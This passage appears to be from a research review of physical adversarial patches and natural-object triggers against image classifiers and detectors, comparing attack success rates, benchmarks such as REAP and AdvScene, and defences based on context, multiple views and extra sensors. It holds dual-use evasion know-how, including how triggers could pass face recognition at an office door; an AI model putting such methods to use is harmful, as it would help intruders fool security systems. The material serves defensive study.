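With λ = 0.8 and patches about 5% of the size of the box around the person, the AP of the detector YOLOv8-n fell from 86.4 to 33.1. A patch made with Hu and colleagues' method lowered it only to 71.0. The AP of RT-DETR-L, a transformer-based detector, stayed higher, at 75.6. But these patches don't have to look like any object. The automatic scores in the comparison measure how much the picture changes, and a screen that keeps changing may itself attract attention.

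The researchers also applied their training method to Li and Ji's patch generator, in a digital attack on a face classifier. With patches covering 2% of the picture, the attack's success rate rose from 78.9% to 88.6%. Small patches can therefore fool a classifier when the attacker fits them to each picture, but a universal trigger can't be fitted this way.

Among later attacks, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles to give them camouflage that suits the scene. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) does the opposite of *DynamicPAE* by looking for one printed texture that misleads video models in unseen videos and along unseen camera paths. *IAP* exposes a weakness in existing defences, because its faint patches fool the network without drawing the heat map towards them. SentiNet uses such a heat map to choose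 which region to test, so it could cut out the wrong one.

Shrinking the trigger puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because certificates are much more common for small patches. A trigger matched to one scene is of little use anywhere else.

Someone could settle the open question about attacks by making a trigger that covers less than 5% of the picture, forces a chosen label throughout the day at one site, and looks as if it belongs there. Defenders would need to show that their method's results don't get worse as the trigger shrinks or takes on the colours of the background.

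### A shared benchmark

Researchers have built several of the parts that a benchmark for natural-object triggers would need:

| Resource | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and triggers released with the TnT paper | Natural-object triggers for classifiers | Triggers adapted to new defences, other kinds of object |
| REAP | Realistic placement of patches on 14,651 road signs | Natural-looking triggers, classifiers |
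| AdvScene | Patches in reconstructed real scenes, for classifiers and detectors | Natural-looking triggers |
| *The Unseen Adversaries* | 40,000 pictures with ten patches, tests on patches left out of training | Natural-looking triggers, adaptive attacks |
| PAN, by Li and colleagues | Human ratings of attacks in scenes | Tests of defences |

For every sign in its street photographs, *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) calculates how a flat patch would look at that sign's angle and in its light. It adjusts for lighting by changing each brightness value P to α · P + β, with α and β estimated from the sign itself. Existing patches failed on most of the pictures, although similar attacks almost always succeed in simpler tests. Success rates in simple simulations were also poor predictors of those in *REAP*.

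Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, go a step further and rebuild a real place in three dimensions from photographs. They attach a fixed patch to an object there and can then render it from any viewpoint. To check the method, they printed patches, photographed them in seven scenes and compared the targeted success rates with two kinds of simulation:

| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Patch pasted on the picture | AdvScene |
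|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, up to 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, up to 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Most digital tests paste a patch on the picture, which can thus give results that are off by 60 percentage points in some views. AdvScene does better. Its estimate is close over all photographs, but more than 17 points too high at long range. The digital TnT results also come from pasted flowers.

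More realistic conditions can help the attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, random noise on top of a patch raised the attack success rate against the classifier ResNet-50 from 7% to about 28%. A benchmark therefore needs camera noise as well as realistic angles and light.

It also needs attacks that adapt to each defence, so it should include the search program and the generators as well as a fixed set of triggers. Results should include the number of attempts the attacker had. If one search in 1,000 finds a trigger that gets past the defence, 3,000 searches have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

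Attack success, clean accuracy and false alarms should all be measured at the same setting of the defence. Suppose a strict threshold lets through 3% of attacks but flags 40% of harmless flowers, while a loose one lets through 45% of attacks and flags 1% of the flowers. Reporting the best figure from each setting would give 3% and 1%, which the defence never achieves together. Since attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate also has to be measured on many thousands of clean pictures, including plenty with harmless objects of the same kind as the triggers.

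Another difficulty is that a benchmark that assumes clean networks have no triggers would count the discovery of a TnT as a false alarm. Testers in a research programme on detecting Trojans considered patches that act like Trojan triggers on clean networks, and called them "natural vulnerabilities" (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026).

No resource in the table includes both natural-object triggers for classifiers and adaptive attacks while also measuring clean accuracy and false alarms. A benchmark that did all of this would fill the gap if independent groups could use it to attack each other's defences.

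### Does the object belong there?

A defender can check whether the network's answer fits the scene. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built such a check for object detectors. For each object class, they trained an autoencoder on the usual relations between that class and its surroundings. If a detector reports a speed-limit sign in the middle of a crossroads, the autoencoder for speed-limit signs reconstructs these relations poorly, and the check raises an alarm. In most tests, it ranked an attacked region as more suspicious than a clean one over 95% of the time.

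In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) then attacked this defence with full knowledge of it. They altered the picture until the detector gave the wrong label, calculated which relations would satisfy the autoencoder, and altered the picture again to produce both. In most cases the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and passed the check more than 80% of the time. Yin and colleagues conclude that robust checks of context are still an open problem. However, their attack could change every pixel slightly, so it could also adjust the other objects in the scene. A TnT flower changes only the region it covers, so evading the check might be harder with a TnT.

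It is easier for the TnT attacker to choose a wrong label that fits the scene. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) describes a similar check that misses a bus labelled as a car, since both belong on a road. The researchers argue that such mistakes do less harm because a self-driving car would avoid either vehicle. That argument fails for face recognition. An intruder at an office door wants to be identified as a colleague with access. That identity fits the scene, and so does the trigger flower if the intruder carries it in a bouquet.

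To solve the problem, a defence based on scene context would have to catch wrong labels that are plausible in the scene and still accept real objects in unusual places.

### Several frames and viewpoints

A few seconds of video give the defender many chances to notice the classifier's answer changing between frames. *AD²* (2026) proposes a learned detector for driving systems that compares images from three overlapping cameras and from two successive moments. It looks for signs that the views don't fit together or that the scene changes unnaturally.

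A printed flower is a real object and looks consistent from one frame to the next, but its effect on the network may change. If a trigger works in 45% of views, and the views are independent, it works in all of five views only 2% of the time. At 90%, the share of frames in which the printed TnTs worked, it works in all five 59% of the time. A classifier that is right in 90% of views would also give the correct label in all five only 59% of the time, so requiring full agreement would cause many false alarms. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, however, which makes both a working trigger and a correct label more likely to persist across all five.

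Attackers can aim for a steady effect. *AdvSerial* tested its pattern on Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines information over time. The detector filtered out earlier attacks whose effect varied between frames, but not the new pattern, which suppressed detections of people consistently across views.

Moving the camera gives the defender more control. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, use two networks that work in a loop. One interprets the latest picture together with a memory of the earlier ones. The other picks the camera movement that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, improved the method by training it to plan several movements ahead. Their system, REIN-EAD, learned from patches made in advance, and they then tested it on other attacks. For face recognition,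 they measured how often a patch made one person pass for another:

| System | Ordinary patch attack | Attack built for many viewpoints | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Random camera movements | 5% | 77% | 77% |
| REIN-EAD | 1% | 7% | 4% |

Random extra views stop an ordinary patch but not one designed to work from many angles. Defending against the second kind depended on choosing the views and combining them well. The success rate reported for the adaptive attack looks too low. An attacker who knows the defence could reuse the patch that succeeded 7% of the time, so the adaptive attack was not the strongest one available.

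Classifying three-dimensional objects is a task closer to the TnT setting. On it, REIN-EAD kept the success rate of most attacks below 5%, but an adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the other defences, at 45% for DIFFender, 60% for DOA and 90% for PAD. The patches covered a fifth of the box around the object, but Yang and colleagues did not test flowers or other natural-looking triggers.

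A well-placed natural object could still get past a defence. A fixed camera can't see behind a bouquet, and a flower pinned to someone's hat stays in view as the person turns. The attacker could also use a three-dimensional object instead of a flat print, a case Yuan and Zhang leave to future work. A general defence would keep the attack's success rate low for solid natural objects optimised for every possible camera position.

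### Other tasks and sensors

Different networks may make different mistakes about the same object. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a car drove towards a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern. At 25 and 20 metres, the car's object detector missed the sign. A second network, which outlines each object, still found it, and the disagreement exposed the attack. But the researchers had optimised the pattern only against the detector. An attacker who knew about both networks would try to fool them together.

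Other sensors measure things that a photograph doesn't show. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distances, so it can tell a flat picture of a flower from a real one. An infrared camera responds to heat radiation. The power that a surface radiates per unit of area is

ε · σ · T⁴,

where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, depends on the material. Printed paper may therefore look blank in infrared even though it shows a colourful flower in visible light.

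Attackers have countered this too. *MEC-Patch* (2026) combines materials with different colours and emissivities so that one patch has suitable patterns in both kinds of light. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and a lidar at once and evaded every combined detector in the test. Another attack used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. These objects hide themselves or other things from detectors in cars, and the survey does not describe them as natural-looking.

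An attacker using a TnT may not need any special material. A plastic or silk flower with the right colours has the shape of a flower, so a lidar scan would show nothing unusual. The scan also wouldn't show whether the person holding the flower is Barack Obama. Extra sensors help most when they can check the same fact as the camera, such as a person's identity at a door that also has an access card reader. A combined system would be convincing if it resisted an object optimised against all its sensors and still accepted harmless objects made of similar materials.

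### Competing routes

Researchers disagree about which of these approaches deserves most effort. Wu and colleagues argue for moving the camera, because defences that work on a single picture depend on assumptions about the attack that an attacker can violate. The strongest evidence for their view comes from clothing-style camouflage patterns, which have few of the sharp contrasts that other defences detect. In driving simulations by Yang and colleagues, such a pattern cut the average precision (AP) for vehicles from 81 to 39. Four defences that clean the picture left AP between 37 and 51, while REIN-EAD, which moves the camera, raised it to 83.

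Hingun and colleagues argue for adversarial training, which stopped existing patches almost completely on the road signs in REAP, with only a small loss on clean pictures. It also works with a fixed camera and doesn't assume a particular number or size of patches. But REAP contains no natural-looking triggers, so these results don't establish whether adversarial training would stop TnTs under realistic conditions.

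The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) covers attacks on models that answer questions about driving scenes. It recommends checking whether objects, text and answers agree across cameras and sensor types, and warns that protecting only the final answer is unlikely to be enough, since several attacks act on earlier stages of the model. Yin and colleagues are more sceptical of such checks, because a check that uses a neural network gives the attacker another network to fool. The researchers whose check missed the bus see context as an addition to other defences.

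Some of this disagreement arises because the groups have different systems in mind. A robot can walk round a suspicious object, while a camera above a door must rely on training, context or an access card. The experiment with unfamiliar objects could also compare the approaches directly. If moving the camera works because it gathers information about the scene, REIN-EAD should do about as well against feathers as against flowers. An adversarially trained network should show a larger gap between the two, unless it has learned to ignore minor objects in general.
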